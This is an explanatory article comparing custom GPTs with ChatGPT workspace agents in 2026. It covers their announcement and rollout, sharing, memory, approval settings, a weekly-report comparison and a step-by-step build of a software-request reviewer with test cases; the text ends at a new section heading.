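# ChatGPT workspace agents as the successor to custom GPTs

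## Custom GPTs and the April 2026 announcement

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, set up for a particular purpose, such as answering staff questions about travel expenses. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. On 22 April 2026 it introduced workspace agents, which are shared assistants for organisations that carry out multi-step tasks in ChatGPT and the workplace messaging service Slack. The company presented the agents as a further development of custom GPTs and said it would soon make it easy to convert GPTs into agents. Custom GPTs still work in early December 2026, but most are due to be retired within days. *GPTs in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main help page for the product, gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

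People usually shorten "custom GPT" to "GPT", which is easy to confuse with the names of OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5.5. A custom GPT is a bundle of settings and files that ChatGPT applies on top of a model. When OpenAI withdraws a model, ChatGPT switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current model.

### The parts of a custom GPT

The builder of a GPT can describe its purpose in conversation and let ChatGPT draft the settings, or fill in the fields directly. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains each field. The most important is the instructions, which cover what the GPT should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. ChatGPT applies them to every conversation with the GPT. For work with several steps, OpenAI advises builders to spell out each step (when this happens, do that) and to add short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. The builder of a travel-expenses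 GPT might instruct it to ask for the destination and dates first, then give the spending limit, and send anything above the limit to a manager.

Conversation starters are example prompts that appear when someone opens the GPT. Together with the name and a short description, they show new users what the GPT is for.

Knowledge is a set of up to 20 reference files that the builder uploads, each no larger than 512 MB. OpenAI tells builders to put rules and tone in the instructions instead of these files. In the travel example, the company's rate tables belong in the knowledge files, and the order of the GPT's questions belongs in the instructions. Plain text works best, because a complicated page layout can make a file harder for the GPT to use.

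Capabilities are built-in tools that the builder switches on or off:

- web search;
- image generation;
- Canvas, a space for drafting and revising longer texts;
- Code Interpreter & Data Analysis, which runs calculations and draws charts.

The builder can also recommend a model, though users who have other models available may change it.

The last part links the GPT to outside services, through either an app or a custom action, and the builder has to choose between them. An app, which OpenAI has also called a connector, is a ready-made link between ChatGPT and a service such as Google Drive or Slack, and each user connects it to their own account. A custom action is a link that the builder defines to a service's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. According to OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, a GPT can use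 an action to fetch data, change records or start a process in another system. Well before workspace agents existed, therefore, some GPTs could do more than answer questions.

A GPT can use apps or actions, but not both. A builder who wants the ready-made Google Drive app and a custom link to the company's own booking system has to give one up or write actions for both. With either apps or actions, ChatGPT may send relevant parts of what the user types to the outside service, and OpenAI does not audit or control what that service does with them. The builder cannot read other people's conversations with the GPT.

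A GPT starts each conversation without drawing on saved memory (the details that ChatGPT keeps about a user from one chat to the next), the user's custom instructions or earlier conversations. If an employee corrects the travel GPT on Monday, the correction won't carry over to a new conversation on Tuesday unless the builder adds it to the GPT's instructions. On the web, however, a user can type @ in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation to bring in a GPT, which then works with the context already in that conversation.

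### The terms behind workspace agents

A workspace is an organisation's shared ChatGPT account. Its administrators decide which features members may use. Companies buy workspaces on the Business or Enterprise plan, and educational institutions on the Edu plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* lists a standard Business seat at $20 a month with annual billing and includes workspace agents among the plan's features.

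*Understanding Workspace Agents in K-12 education* (Gulezian, 2026) defines a workspace agent as a reusable workflow with a trigger, a process to follow, approved tools and files, and guardrails. The guardrails specify what the agent should check, when it should pause and when it must ask a person for approval. Gulezian adds that ordinary ChatGPT is often the better choice for one-off writing help or open-ended brainstorming.

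Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs code. Workspace agents run in its cloud environment, so a job can continue after the person who started it has gone home. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils workspace agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report. The agent in effect opens a Codex session with the right tools attached, runs code to fetch and reshape the figures, draws the charts, writes the text and saves what it has learned for the following week.

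MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool or a body of data in the standard's format. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that builders can give an agent both ready-made apps and their own custom MCP connections. These connections serve roughly the same purpose as custom actions in a GPT, which is to reach systems that have no suitable app. The two are technically different, so copying an action across does not turn it into an MCP server.

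A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one task. OpenAI's guide *Plugins and skills* says that skills "save how you want those things done." Unlike a GPT's instructions, which belong to that GPT alone, a skill isn't tied to a single agent, so a builder can pick an existing one, upload one as a file or write a new one. A finance team that has written down how it wants variances explained can use the same skill in its monthly and quarterly reports.

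### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced workspace agents in a blog post, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). It offered them on the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans as a research preview, an early release that users can try while OpenAI keeps changing it. The agents were free to use until 6 May 2026, when OpenAI planned to start charging in credits.

The launch was more gradual than the post suggested. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for the same day describe a rollout over the following weeks, with agents off until an administrator enabled them. Enterprise customers who used Enterprise Key Management, which lets customers control their own encryption keys, could not use agents until 7 May.

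To show what the product was for, OpenAI described five agents that its own teams had built:

- Software Reviewer checks employees' requests for software against approved tools and policies, recommends what to do next and files a ticket with the IT department when one is needed.
- Product Feedback Router watches Slack, support channels and public forums, and turns the comments into prioritised tickets and a weekly summary.
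- Weekly Metrics Reporter collects data every Friday, makes charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team.
- Lead Outreach Agent researches potential customers who have been in touch, scores them against the team's criteria, drafts follow-up emails and updates the customer database.
- Third-Party Risk Manager researches suppliers for signs of sanctions exposure, weak finances or a poor reputation, and writes a structured report.

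All five repeat a process that a team already has, and most of them move material between several systems. They look quite different from the travel-expenses GPT, which waits for a question and answers it. The closest match to that GPT in the post is another agent, built by OpenAI's product team, that answers employees' questions in Slack with links to the relevant documents and can file a ticket for a new problem. The examples show the uses OpenAI had in mind, but the company published no error rates for them and no comparison with a GPT doing the same job.

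### "Evolution" or "successor"

OpenAI called workspace agents "an evolution of GPTs." In a two-sentence editor's note, it said that "GPTs will remain available while teams test workspace agents with their workflows" and that it would soon make it easy to convert GPTs into workspace agents.

The note sounded reassuring but committed OpenAI to very little. The word "while" tied the survival of GPTs to a trial period with no stated end. OpenAI gave no date for "soon" and did not say which parts of a GPT a conversion would carry over. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use GPTs, and many people had built them on personal plans. But OpenAI was offering workspace agents only to organisations and educators, so owners with personal accounts had nothing to convert their GPTs into.

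Two of the press reports stayed close to the company's wording. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new ‘workspace agents’ to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) described the agents as the next evolution of GPTs and reported that GPTs would remain available, with a way to convert them to follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* also said that existing GPTs would remain for now.

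VentureBeat went much further. It used the word "successor" in its headline and reported that OpenAI was deprecating custom GPTs for organisations, meaning that they were marked for withdrawal, on a date still undecided. It said customers on all four plans would have to convert their GPTs into workspace agents, while individuals could keep theirs for the foreseeable future. It attributed the part about individuals to sources at the company and the part about organisations simply to OpenAI.

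The difference mattered to anyone responsible for a company's GPTs. If agents were an evolution, a team could try them when it had time. A compulsory migration would require the team to find out which GPTs existed, who owned them and which ones people relied on before an unknown deadline. OpenAI's post neither required migration nor ruled it out. VentureBeat correctly warned organisations that their GPTs would end, but its reassurance to individuals proved wrong because the retirement later set out in OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* affects every ChatGPT plan.

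### General availability and the Teachers plan

OpenAI declared workspace agents generally available in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu on 22 May 2026, a month after announcing them as a preview (the release notes also list the notice under 21 May). It extended the free period to 6 July and added controls over what an agent may do in each connected app. Administrators on the three plans could now also see agents' activity and usage in their console.

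The May notice did not mention ChatGPT for Teachers, the fourth plan in the April announcement, which is free for verified staff of American schools. OpenAI has published conflicting information about whether this plan still includes agents. A line the company later added at the top of its April post lists the same three plans as the notice, but the original text below it still lists agents as in research preview on all four. In early December 2026, the product page, *Scale your team with workspace agents*, also listed them as in preview on all four. That page is out of date for Business, Enterprise and Edu, so it is weak evidence for Teachers.

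However, *ChatGPT for Teachers*, OpenAI's help page for the plan, did not list workspace agents among the included features as of late November, though it listed apps, shared projects, plugins and several newer products. This omission is not conclusive, because the title of OpenAI's help page on workspace agents also leaves out Edu, which the May notice expressly includes. Still, the only sources that put agents on the Teachers plan are the April text and a product page that repeats it, so the plan was most likely part of the preview but not of general availability. A school on that plan can check whether Agents appears in its ChatGPT sidebar before planning any work around them.

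### A different product: Agent Builder

Workspace agents are easy to confuse with Agent Builder, a tool for software developers. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI released it in October 2025 as part of AgentKit, a suite for building and deploying agents. Developers used Agent Builder to design agents for their own products, whereas employees can make workspace agents inside ChatGPT without programming experience. OpenAI also uses the name "agent builder", in lower case, for the ChatGPT screen where people create and edit workspace agents.

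According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 3 June 2026 that it was withdrawing Agent Builder, a developer tool, and would shut it down on 30 November. ChatKit, another part of the AgentKit suite, will remain available. The shutdown does not affect agents that teams have made in ChatGPT.

In June 2026, OpenAI suggested that developers who had to move from an older product use either workspace agents or the Agents SDK, a toolkit for writing agents in code. It had similarly proposed in April to move custom GPT users to workspace agents. In September, however, it directed owners of custom GPTs to plugins, packages that combine reusable instructions with connected apps.

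## What changed between a custom GPT and a workspace agent

A workspace agent has most of the parts of a custom GPT, including instructions, reference files, built-in tools and links to outside services. The bigger changes are in what can start it, how long it can run without a person and whose accounts it can use.

The table below compares the two products as of early December 2026. Some details on agents' memory and accounts come from OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (29 April 2026) and may have changed since. The entry on how administrators manage GPTs draws on OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

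| | Custom GPT | Workspace agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone signed in to ChatGPT who has access to it, including the general public if the builder published it | Members of the organisation who have permission to run agents |
| What starts a run | A user's message | A user's message in ChatGPT or Slack, a schedule, or a call from another program |
| How long it works | Until it has answered the message | Through many steps in the cloud, even after the user has left |
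| Memory | None between conversations | Notes from earlier runs, separate for each user in ChatGPT and for each Slack channel |
| Code and files | Up to 20 reference files and an optional tool for calculations and charts | A cloud workspace where it can run code and create files |
| Outside tools | Apps or custom actions, but not both | Apps and custom MCP connections together |
| Whose account it acts from | With apps, the user's own | The user's own or a shared, agent-owned account |
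| Model choice | The builder recommends a model, and users may change it | The builder chooses the model and how much reasoning it does |
| Administration | Controls on creating and sharing GPTs, on apps and on the web domains that actions may contact | Controls on running, building and publishing agents, on shared connections and on Slack; on Enterprise and Edu, a record of every run |
| Billing | No separate charge | Credits for each run, with some usage included on Business |
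| Plans | All plans, but OpenAI has ended the creation of new GPTs on personal accounts and in most Enterprise workspaces | Business, Enterprise and Edu |

In its April announcement, OpenAI advertised agents as easy to share, quick to build, and able to keep working while people are away. GPTs already offered all three to some degree.

### Sharing

Teams could share GPTs long before workspace agents existed. In a managed workspace, the owner of a GPT can let colleagues chat with it, view its settings or edit it. If the owner leaves the organisation, ChatGPT transfers the GPT to a workspace owner, who can pass it on to someone else.

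When an editor saves better instructions for a shared GPT, everyone who opens it afterwards gets them. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* listed a similar benefit for shared agents, that an improvement reaches all their users immediately, but shared GPTs have this advantage too.

The shared directory, which lists the agents that members have published to the whole organisation, adds little. It helps people find agents their colleagues have built, but they could already browse the GPTs available to them. Sharing controls are less precise for agents than for GPTs. According to OpenAI, the builder can keep an agent private, open it to anyone in the organisation who has the link, or publish it in the directory. The owner of a GPT can also share it with particular people and decide which of them may edit it. For example, a finance manager can let two deputies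 maintain a GPT and twenty other people only use it. OpenAI's help page describes no equivalent setting for an individual agent, although administrators can decide which roles may build agents and which may only run them.

A bigger change is that an agent's users can share a connected account. When a GPT uses an app, each user connects their own account, so a colleague without access to the sales database can't get sales figures through the GPT. An agent's builder can instead attach an agent-owned account, which is then used for everyone who runs the agent. Custom actions in GPTs can already use a single key supplied by the builder, but agents extend this sharing to ready-made apps such as Google Drive. Sharing an account risks letting colleagues see data or make changes that their own permissions would not allow.

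Slack access is the clearest gain. GPTs work only in ChatGPT, so someone who wants to use one during a Slack discussion has to ask the question in ChatGPT and copy the answer back. An agent can reply in the channel, either to every message or only when someone mentions it. Since 28 May it has also been able to answer relevant follow-up messages in the same thread. Everyone in the channel sees the answer, so colleagues can correct any mistakes. But Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in to the connected services, so an agent there must use shared connections for all its apps.

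OpenAI also said in its announcement that agents improve as teams use them, because they have memory and people can correct them in conversation. But according to the security overview, an agent's memory in ChatGPT is separate for each user, so one analyst's correction does not change what a colleague gets. In Slack, the whole channel shares the memory. To correct an agent for the whole organisation, someone has to edit its instructions, as with a GPT.

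### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the request, then chooses a first step, such as searching the company's support tickets. The software around the model carries out that step and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop continues until the task is complete or the agent needs a person's approval.

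Suppose an agent handles complaints about a mobile app, and a customer reports that the app crashes when they upload a photo. The agent searches the existing tickets and finds one about the same crash. If that ticket is still open, the agent adds the new complaint to it. If the developers have marked the crash as fixed, the agent opens a new ticket, links it to the old one and alerts the team. The agent can choose between these steps only after reading the old ticket.

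OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026), a training guide published with the launch, contrasts this with conventional automation, in which a designer defines every step and the software follows the same path each time. An agent's model interprets what it finds and can change its approach within limits set by the builder. The agent can therefore handle untidy information better, but it is harder to test because a good result on one complaint does not guarantee a good result on a similar one.

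GPTs could already do this to a limited extent. If a GPT writes code for a calculation and the code fails, ChatGPT can read the error, correct the code and run it again within the same reply. A GPT can also look up a record through an app or a custom action and use it in the answer. But once ChatGPT has replied, the GPT does nothing more until the user writes again, even if a deadline arrives or a new complaint comes in.

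An agent can start without anyone opening ChatGPT. It can run on a schedule, in response to a Slack message, or when another program starts it through an API, for instance after a supplier submits a form. That program receives only a confirmation that the run is in the queue and cannot retrieve the agent's answer, so the builder has to tell the agent to put its result somewhere people will find it, such as a shared document.

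Approval settings also limit how much an agent can do alone. By default, an agent needs a person's approval before every write action, meaning any step that changes something in an outside service. An agent that runs overnight can collect information and draft an email, but someone has to approve sending it. The builder can switch off this check for some apps. An agent can therefore handle an entire workflow on its own, as OpenAI's product page advertises, only if it changes nothing outside ChatGPT or its builder has switched off the check for the apps it changes.

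By autumn, workspace agents were no longer the only part of ChatGPT that could do recurring work. According to its release notes, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can also run on a schedule, in July. On 29 September it added team tasks for Enterprise customers, which are recurring jobs that colleagues maintain together and that use connections approved by the organisation. OpenAI's example, a weekly project update posted to Slack, is very close to what it had offered workspace agents for in April. The same day, it gave Enterprise customers a general ChatGPT assistant that people can mention in Slack and Microsoft Teams. A team that only wants a regular update may no longer need a workspace agent.

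### Building in minutes

OpenAI promised in its announcement that teams could build an agent in minutes by describing the job to ChatGPT. People could already make a GPT in much the same way, using OpenAI's conversational builder.

The builder drafts more for an agent than for a custom GPT. It proposes the steps, tools and trigger, which the user can change before continuing. It also guides the user through connecting apps and can add rules about when the agent should stop for approval. Since 28 May, ChatGPT has asked questions during setup to fill in missing details. Users can also start from templates, which include skills and suggested tools, for areas such as finance and sales.

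The builder of an agent also fixes its model and reasoning effort, whereas the builder of a custom GPT could only recommend a model. This removes one source of week-to-week variation in a regular report.

Ankur Bhatt, who works in AI engineering at the business software company Rippling, said in OpenAI's announcement that "the hard part of building an agent is not the model" but the integrations, memory and user experience. He said a sales consultant at Rippling built an agent without help from engineers. The agent researches potential customers, summarises sales calls and posts briefings in Slack, work that had taken sales staff five or six hours a week. OpenAI chose this testimonial to promote the product, and Bhatt did not say how long the agent took to build or how often its briefings contain mistakes. Still, the ready-made connections are plausibly why the consultant did not need an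 engineer.

If a company keeps its orders in a system that has no suitable app, someone still has to provide an MCP server for it, just as someone had to define a custom action for a GPT. The builder also has to decide when the agent should run, whose account it should use and which changes need approval. A GPT that only answers questions from its files raises none of these issues. ChatGPT may draft an agent in minutes, but testing it and agreeing on its permissions can take much longer.

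### A Friday metrics report in both products

Weekly Metrics Reporter, one of the agents OpenAI described at launch, is a good basis for comparing the two products. Suppose a sales team wants a report in its Slack channel every Friday at 3 p.m. with the week's orders by region, a comparison with the previous week, a chart and a short summary. The figures are in a Google Drive spreadsheet.

To make the comparison fair, the GPT in this example has the Google Drive app and the tool for calculations and charts. The agent has the same tools, plus a schedule and a connection to Slack.

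| Step | With a custom GPT | With a workspace agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the report | The GPT waits until an employee opens it and asks for the report. | The schedule starts the run at 3 p.m. |
| 2. Get the figures | ChatGPT reads the spreadsheet through the employee's account. If the app cannot reach it, the GPT waits for the employee to upload a copy. | The agent reads the spreadsheet through a shared account. |
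| 3. Check the figures | ChatGPT finds that one region is missing. Unless the instructions cover this, the GPT waits for the employee to decide what to do. | The agent looks for the missing figures elsewhere on Google Drive. If it cannot find them, it notes the gap or asks a person, depending on its instructions. |
| 4. Find last week's results | ChatGPT opens last week's report if the employee saved it on Google Drive. Otherwise, the GPT waits for a copy. | The agent opens the report that it saved the week before. |
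| 5. Calculate and draw the chart | ChatGPT runs code. | The agent runs code. |
| 6. Write the summary | ChatGPT writes a draft, and the employee asks for any changes. | The agent writes a draft to the format in its instructions. |
| 7. Share the report | The GPT's work is over. The employee copies the report into Slack. | The agent asks for approval, then posts the report through the Slack app. |
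| 8. Repeat the following week | The GPT waits until the employee asks again. | The schedule starts the next run. |

Both products do much the same work to calculate the figures, draw the chart and write the summary. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to remember the report, start it or move it into Slack. With the default settings, someone still has to approve the post on Friday afternoon, but that takes less effort than guiding a GPT through the whole job.

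The builder could also remove the approval step. The report would then arrive without any human effort, but nobody would check it before the whole team saw it. If a region were missing, an unattended agent might publish a total that leaves it out, whereas an employee using the GPT would probably notice the gap before posting the report.

OpenAI's accounting team has an agent whose output is easier to check. It prepares parts of the month-end accounts and produces working papers showing the figures it used and control totals, which reviewers can compare with the original records. Similarly, the sales team could have its agent list the number of regions and the total number of orders below the chart.

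Each run of the agent also costs credits. A typical run with GPT-5.5 used 5 to 25 credits on OpenAI's mid-2026 rate card, so a weekly report would use 260 to 1,300 a year.

### Tasks and users that agents do not suit

OpenAI's *Workspace Agents for Faculty-Staff Follow-Along Resource Guide* (June 2026) advised university staff to use an agent when work has to gather context, use apps, run regularly or send results to other people. It recommended a skill when they only need a repeatable answer, a standard format, a checklist or a consistent tone, which is all that many GPTs provide.

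A style guide is a typical case. An employee pastes in a paragraph, and the GPT applies the company's rules on spelling, tone and punctuation. It does not need a schedule or access to anyone's email. Its lack of memory is useful because every writer gets the same rules, regardless of what they asked before. An agent could do the same job, but the company would have to pay for each run and manage another set of permissions without getting a better answer.

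A tutor is also better suited to conversation than to independent work, because the student learns by attempting a problem and responding to hints. An agent's memory would help over a long course, since a GPT cannot recall what a student found difficult last week. However, a teacher could publish a GPT for students with free personal accounts, whereas an agent is available only within an organisation's workspace.

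OpenAI does not offer workspace agents on Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts. A freelancer who wanted one would need a Business workspace, which requires at least two seats. Two standard seats cost $50 a month, or $480 a year with annual billing.

Adults with Plus or Pro accounts in supported regions have a similar option. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a dot as a personal assistant that has its own computer, connects to the user's apps and continues working between conversations. A dot might well be able to prepare the freelancer's weekly report. But it works for one person, so it can't replace a GPT that a teacher shares with a class or a builder offers to the public. OpenAI does not list Free or Go among the plans that include dots.

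## Building and publishing an agent

A good first task for a workspace agent comes up often, draws on sources the builder can name, and produces something a person can check. Frequent use makes the setup time worthwhile, and the builder needs to know the sources to connect the right apps and files. A checkable result matters most, because without one the builder can't tell whether a test has passed.

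Handling requests for new software is a good task for an agent because employees send them every week, the answers depend on a written policy and a list of approved products, and someone in the IT department can say whether a recommendation was right. A task such as "improve our choice of suppliers" is less suitable because it has no agreed sources or obvious right answer.

The task should also be small. In a one-page training guide, OpenAI advises builders to start with "a slice of work, not an entire job" and to ask whether they could explain it to a new teammate in ten minutes. An agent for software requests might recommend a product and draft a ticket, while people handle the purchase. OpenAI Academy's *How to Build a Workspace Agent for Higher Education* (2026) adds that an agent needs an owner who can keep improving it.

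It helps to write down the agent's job before opening ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace Agent Requirements Doc*, a template for this purpose, has boxes for the agent's mission, its tasks in order, the information it needs, the systems it may read or change, its output, the criteria for a good result, and when it should stop and ask. Tests depend on the last two, which people tend to leave vague.

### Starting the agent

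The builder opens Agents in the ChatGPT sidebar and selects Create. Anyone who can't do so probably lacks permission. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, agents were on by default at launch in Business workspaces but not in Enterprise ones.

There are three ways to begin:

- A template is quickest when the company already works much as the template assumes. The builder chooses one, picks its tools and gets a draft to refine. Someone then has to remove any steps that don't fit, such as a check in a system that the company doesn't use.
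- A description suits most new agents. The builder types what the agent should do, and ChatGPT drafts a plan.
- A blank start suits someone who already has finished instructions, perhaps from a custom GPT. It skips the draft plan, so nobody gets an early chance to spot a misunderstanding.

A team that already has a similar agent can also duplicate it and edit the copy.

A description of an agent works better when it includes exceptions. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) shows how to build an agent that prepares salespeople for customer meetings. The opening prompt names the calendar and the document store, limits company news to the last 30 days, and sets each brief at two to three pages. It also tells the agent to skip internal meetings and prepare Monday's briefs on Friday. The setup questions that OpenAI introduced on 28 May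 can fill some gaps, but ChatGPT may not ask about an exception that only the team knows.

Mistakes are easiest to correct in the draft plan, before ChatGPT has written the full instructions or set up the tools. The builder should check what starts the agent, which systems it uses, the order of its steps and where the result goes. Selecting "Build this agent" then opens the agent builder, where they can edit the settings directly or ask ChatGPT to change them. OpenAI recommends direct edits for small, specific changes and asking ChatGPT when the cause of a problem is unclear.

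### Tools, skills, files and model

Tools include apps, custom MCP connections and built-in functions such as web search. An app is the simpler choice where one exists. In OpenAI's *Build Hour*, a recorded demonstration from the preview period, the presenter built a software reviewer that read a list of approved products from Google Sheets. He said he had used a spreadsheet to keep the demonstration simple, and that OpenAI's internal version reads a software-management platform through a custom MCP connection. A small company could reasonably use a spreadsheet too.

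The builder chooses each app's account and approval settings and can also switch off individual actions. The presenter's meeting agent only had to read his calendar, so he switched off every action that could change an event.

Reference material can come from an uploaded file or a connected app. A file is easy to add and stays the same until someone replaces it, which suits a policy that changes once a year. A list of licences changes every week, so the agent should read the live version through an app. OpenAI allows files up to 512 MB each and 10 GB in total per agent, but warns that large collections can slow an agent down or stop it from running.

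A rule that only this agent needs can go in its instructions, while a method that several teams share belongs in a skill. Memory is useful for an agent that prepares one person's meetings, but of little use for a reviewing agent that should treat every employee alike.

On 28 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5 and a choice of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More effort can help when the agent has to weigh conflicting evidence, but it makes runs slower and usually more expensive. Since 6 July, OpenAI has charged Enterprise workspaces for agent runs based on how much text the model reads and produces. A sensible approach is to start with moderate effort and raise it only if the agent has the right information and still reasons badly, since extra effort can't replace missing information.

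### Preview and creation

Preview lets the builder run the agent before anyone else can use it. The builder can see each step, including the files the agent opened and the apps it used. These steps may show a problem even when the answer is correct, such as the agent finding the answer on a public website instead of in the company's policy.

An agent can take real actions in Preview. In its meeting example, OpenAI tells builders to check that the expected files exist, that the email arrived and that its links open. An agent that files tickets should therefore use a test project until it works. OpenAI also suggests running the agent on a past meeting and comparing its brief with one a person wrote. The IT department can do the same with old software requests, since it knows how they turned out.

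When the tests pass, the builder selects Create, which publishes the first version. The builder sets the agent's audience separately, so publishing doesn't make it visible to the whole organisation.

### Sharing and later versions

Private access suits testing, and sharing by link suits a trial with one department, although colleagues can pass the link on. The shared directory makes sense once the agent has an owner and a description of what new users need to give it and what they will get back.

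In June 2026 OpenAI's help page listed only those three settings. By the autumn, OpenAI had added invitations for named colleagues and, in eligible workspaces, for groups. The owner can give each person or group "Can chat" or "Can edit" access, so agents now offer much the same control as shared GPTs. Editors can change the instructions and publish new versions, but only the owner can delete the agent, list it in the directory or set up its custom MCP connections.

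People with "Can chat" access can also read the agent's instructions, so a company should leave out anything it wants to keep from staff, such as the price below which IT approves every purchase.

Publishing in the directory may require a further permission. On 28 May OpenAI let Enterprise and Edu administrators control which roles could publish there. The Business release notes for that day list the other new features but not this one. However, the current help page covers Business and describes the control without excluding that plan, so a Business administrator can check for it in the workspace's settings.

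Changes to a published agent stay in a draft until someone selects Update. Editors share one draft, and ChatGPT does not merge changes that two people make at once. The person who saves second sees a conflict message and has to load the newer draft, which replaces their own, so they should copy any unsaved work first.

Version history lets the owner preview an earlier version and publish it again. Republishing is the quickest fix when an update makes results worse, but it cannot withdraw tickets or emails the faulty version has already sent. Deleting an agent is permanent.

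### A software-request reviewer

Suppose a company wants an agent like OpenAI's Software Reviewer. The IT department gives it four sources:

- a Google Sheets list of approved software, with each product's purpose, permitted data and free licences;
- the company's software policy, as an uploaded file;
- software makers' own websites, through web search;
- Jira, the company's ticketing system, where the agent may only create tickets in one project.

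The builder starts from a description, then edits the instructions that ChatGPT drafts until they read:

> Review employees' requests for software and recommend what to do next.
>
> 1. Find out which product the employee wants, what it is for, how many people will use it and what data they will put into it. If anything is missing, ask for all of it in one message and wait for the reply.
> 2. Search the approved-software list by purpose as well as by product name.
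> 3. If an approved product does the job, recommend it and say how many licences are free.
> 4. If no approved product does the job, use the software comparison skill.
> 5. If the company would need to buy anything, draft an IT ticket and ask for approval before filing it.
>
> Cite the row of the list or the section of the policy that supports each recommendation. Never tell an employee that a purchase is approved. If a request involves customer data, or if the list and the policy conflict, make no recommendation and refer the employee to the security team.

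The procurement team writes the skill, as it did for OpenAI's demonstration. It can use the same skill when existing licences come up for renewal:

> Compare the requested product with the closest approved one on four points: whether it does the task, its yearly cost per person, where it stores data, and whether employees can sign in with their company account. Take facts only from the approved-software list, the policy and the maker's website. Write "not found" where a fact is missing. End with one sentence recommending a purchase, a trial or neither.

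OpenAI advises testing an agent with both straightforward requests and messy ones that lack context. The builder writes down the expected results before running any of the five tests, so as not to lower the standard after seeing a plausible answer.

| Test request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A marketing employee wants a particular diagramming tool for two people, to draw the steps by which customers sign up. No customer details will go into it. | The agent recommends the approved diagramming tool, cites its row and gives the number of free licences. It drafts no ticket. |
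| An employee asks for "that new notes app". | The agent asks for the product, purpose, number of users and type of data in one message, then waits. |
| An accountant wants the approved PDF editor for internal forms, but all its licences are in use. | The agent recommends the editor, says that no licence is free, drafts a ticket for one more and asks before filing it. |
| A sales manager wants software to transcribe calls with clients. The data will be "just our recordings". | The agent makes no recommendation and refers the manager to the security team. |
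| An engineer wants 3D modelling software for prototypes, which no approved product can replace. The engineer says a director has agreed and asks the agent to skip the checks. | The agent makes the comparison anyway. It drafts a ticket that records the director's agreement as unconfirmed, and asks before filing it. |

Suppose the fourth test fails. The agent finds an approved transcription tool that the company bought for internal meetings and recommends it to the sales manager. The preview shows that the agent stopped at step 3. The instructions mentioned customer data only at the end and didn't specify that it includes recordings of clients.

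The builder deletes the customer-data rule from the last paragraph and puts a fuller one between steps 1 and 2:

> Before searching for a product, decide whether the request involves customer data, meaning anything that identifies or records a customer, including call recordings, support messages and contracts. If it does, make no recommendation, refer the employee to the security team and stop.

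The builder then runs all five tests again, because the new rule could easily make the agent too cautious. The first test would show this, since its marketing request mentions customers but involves none of their data. If the agent now sends that request to the security team as well, the builder needs to change the definition again.

### Common faults

A vague stopping condition, such as "escalate when necessary," may lead an agent to file a ticket too early in one run and ask for help with a routine request in another. The builder can test a condition that names the event that should stop the agent and the person or team who takes over.

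Missing sources are harder to notice because the answer may still read well. The agent might recommend a popular product without citing the company's list, or give a price that nobody can trace. The preview shows whether the agent opened the right file. If the agent must cite a source for each recommendation, users can also notice when one is missing.

When instructions conflict, the same request can get different answers on different runs. The conflict often arises because a rule appears in both the instructions and a skill, and someone has updated only one of them. Even the completed example in OpenAI's requirements template is inconsistent, because it requires approval before the agent posts to Slack but doesn't list Slack among the systems the agent may use. A builder who copied the example would have to guess whether to connect Slack or delete the rule.

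Some problems are not caused by the agent's instructions. In October and November 2026, users reported that apps they had connected in ChatGPT were missing from the agent builder. One user could see their own custom MCP connections there, but not those shared across the workspace. These reports are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show that an app connected in ChatGPT may not be available to an agent. Anyone building an agent should check that each essential app appears in the agent builder before writing instructions that rely on it.

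Permissions can also limit which apps a builder can add. While an agent is active in Slack, OpenAI lets only its owner add or update apps, and co-editors may be unable to attach accounts that don't belong to the owner. If neither restriction applies, an administrator can check that the app is turned on for the builder's role. When ChatGPT can't use a connected app, OpenAI generally advises users to confirm the workspace and account, then try a new chat. If authorisation isn't the cause, it tells them to contact support instead of reconnecting repeatedly. The software reviewer could use an uploaded copy of the approved-software list for a while, but the licence numbers in it would soon be out of date.

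An app can also work for the builder but fail for everyone else. The bug report *MCP (no-auth) shows as Disconnected for workspace members when workspace-agent is shared* describes a custom MCP connection that was meant to serve everyone who ran the agent, but other members saw it as disconnected and could not connect it. The builder's previews would not reveal this fault, so a colleague with ordinary permissions should try the agent before it goes into the directory.

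### How long setup takes

OpenAI's promise of an agent "in minutes" is fair for a first draft. In an OpenAI Build Hour, the presenter typed a description of his meeting agent, accepted the plan, and adjusted the agent's apps after ChatGPT had written the instructions. He had a working outline in about seven minutes, including his explanations.

He then switched to a version he had prepared earlier, saying he'd "had some time to work with it." He had given ChatGPT feedback on that version and run previews. He also switched to a refined version of the software reviewer before demonstrating it in Slack. He didn't say how long the refinement had taken, and the reviewer was built from a skill the procurement team had already written.

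An agent like the software reviewer can't realistically be ready in minutes. A heading in OpenAI's launch post promised an agent that quickly, and the text under it listed testing the agent "until it works the way you expect" among the things ChatGPT helps with. If each test takes five minutes to run and check, running five tests and repeating them after one correction takes 50 minutes. The company also has to update its software list, agree on what counts as customer data and have a colleague try the agent. A careful builder might finish in an afternoon if the list and policy are in good order, but it could take weeks if the departments disagree about the policy.

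## Choosing an agent's accounts, permissions and approvals

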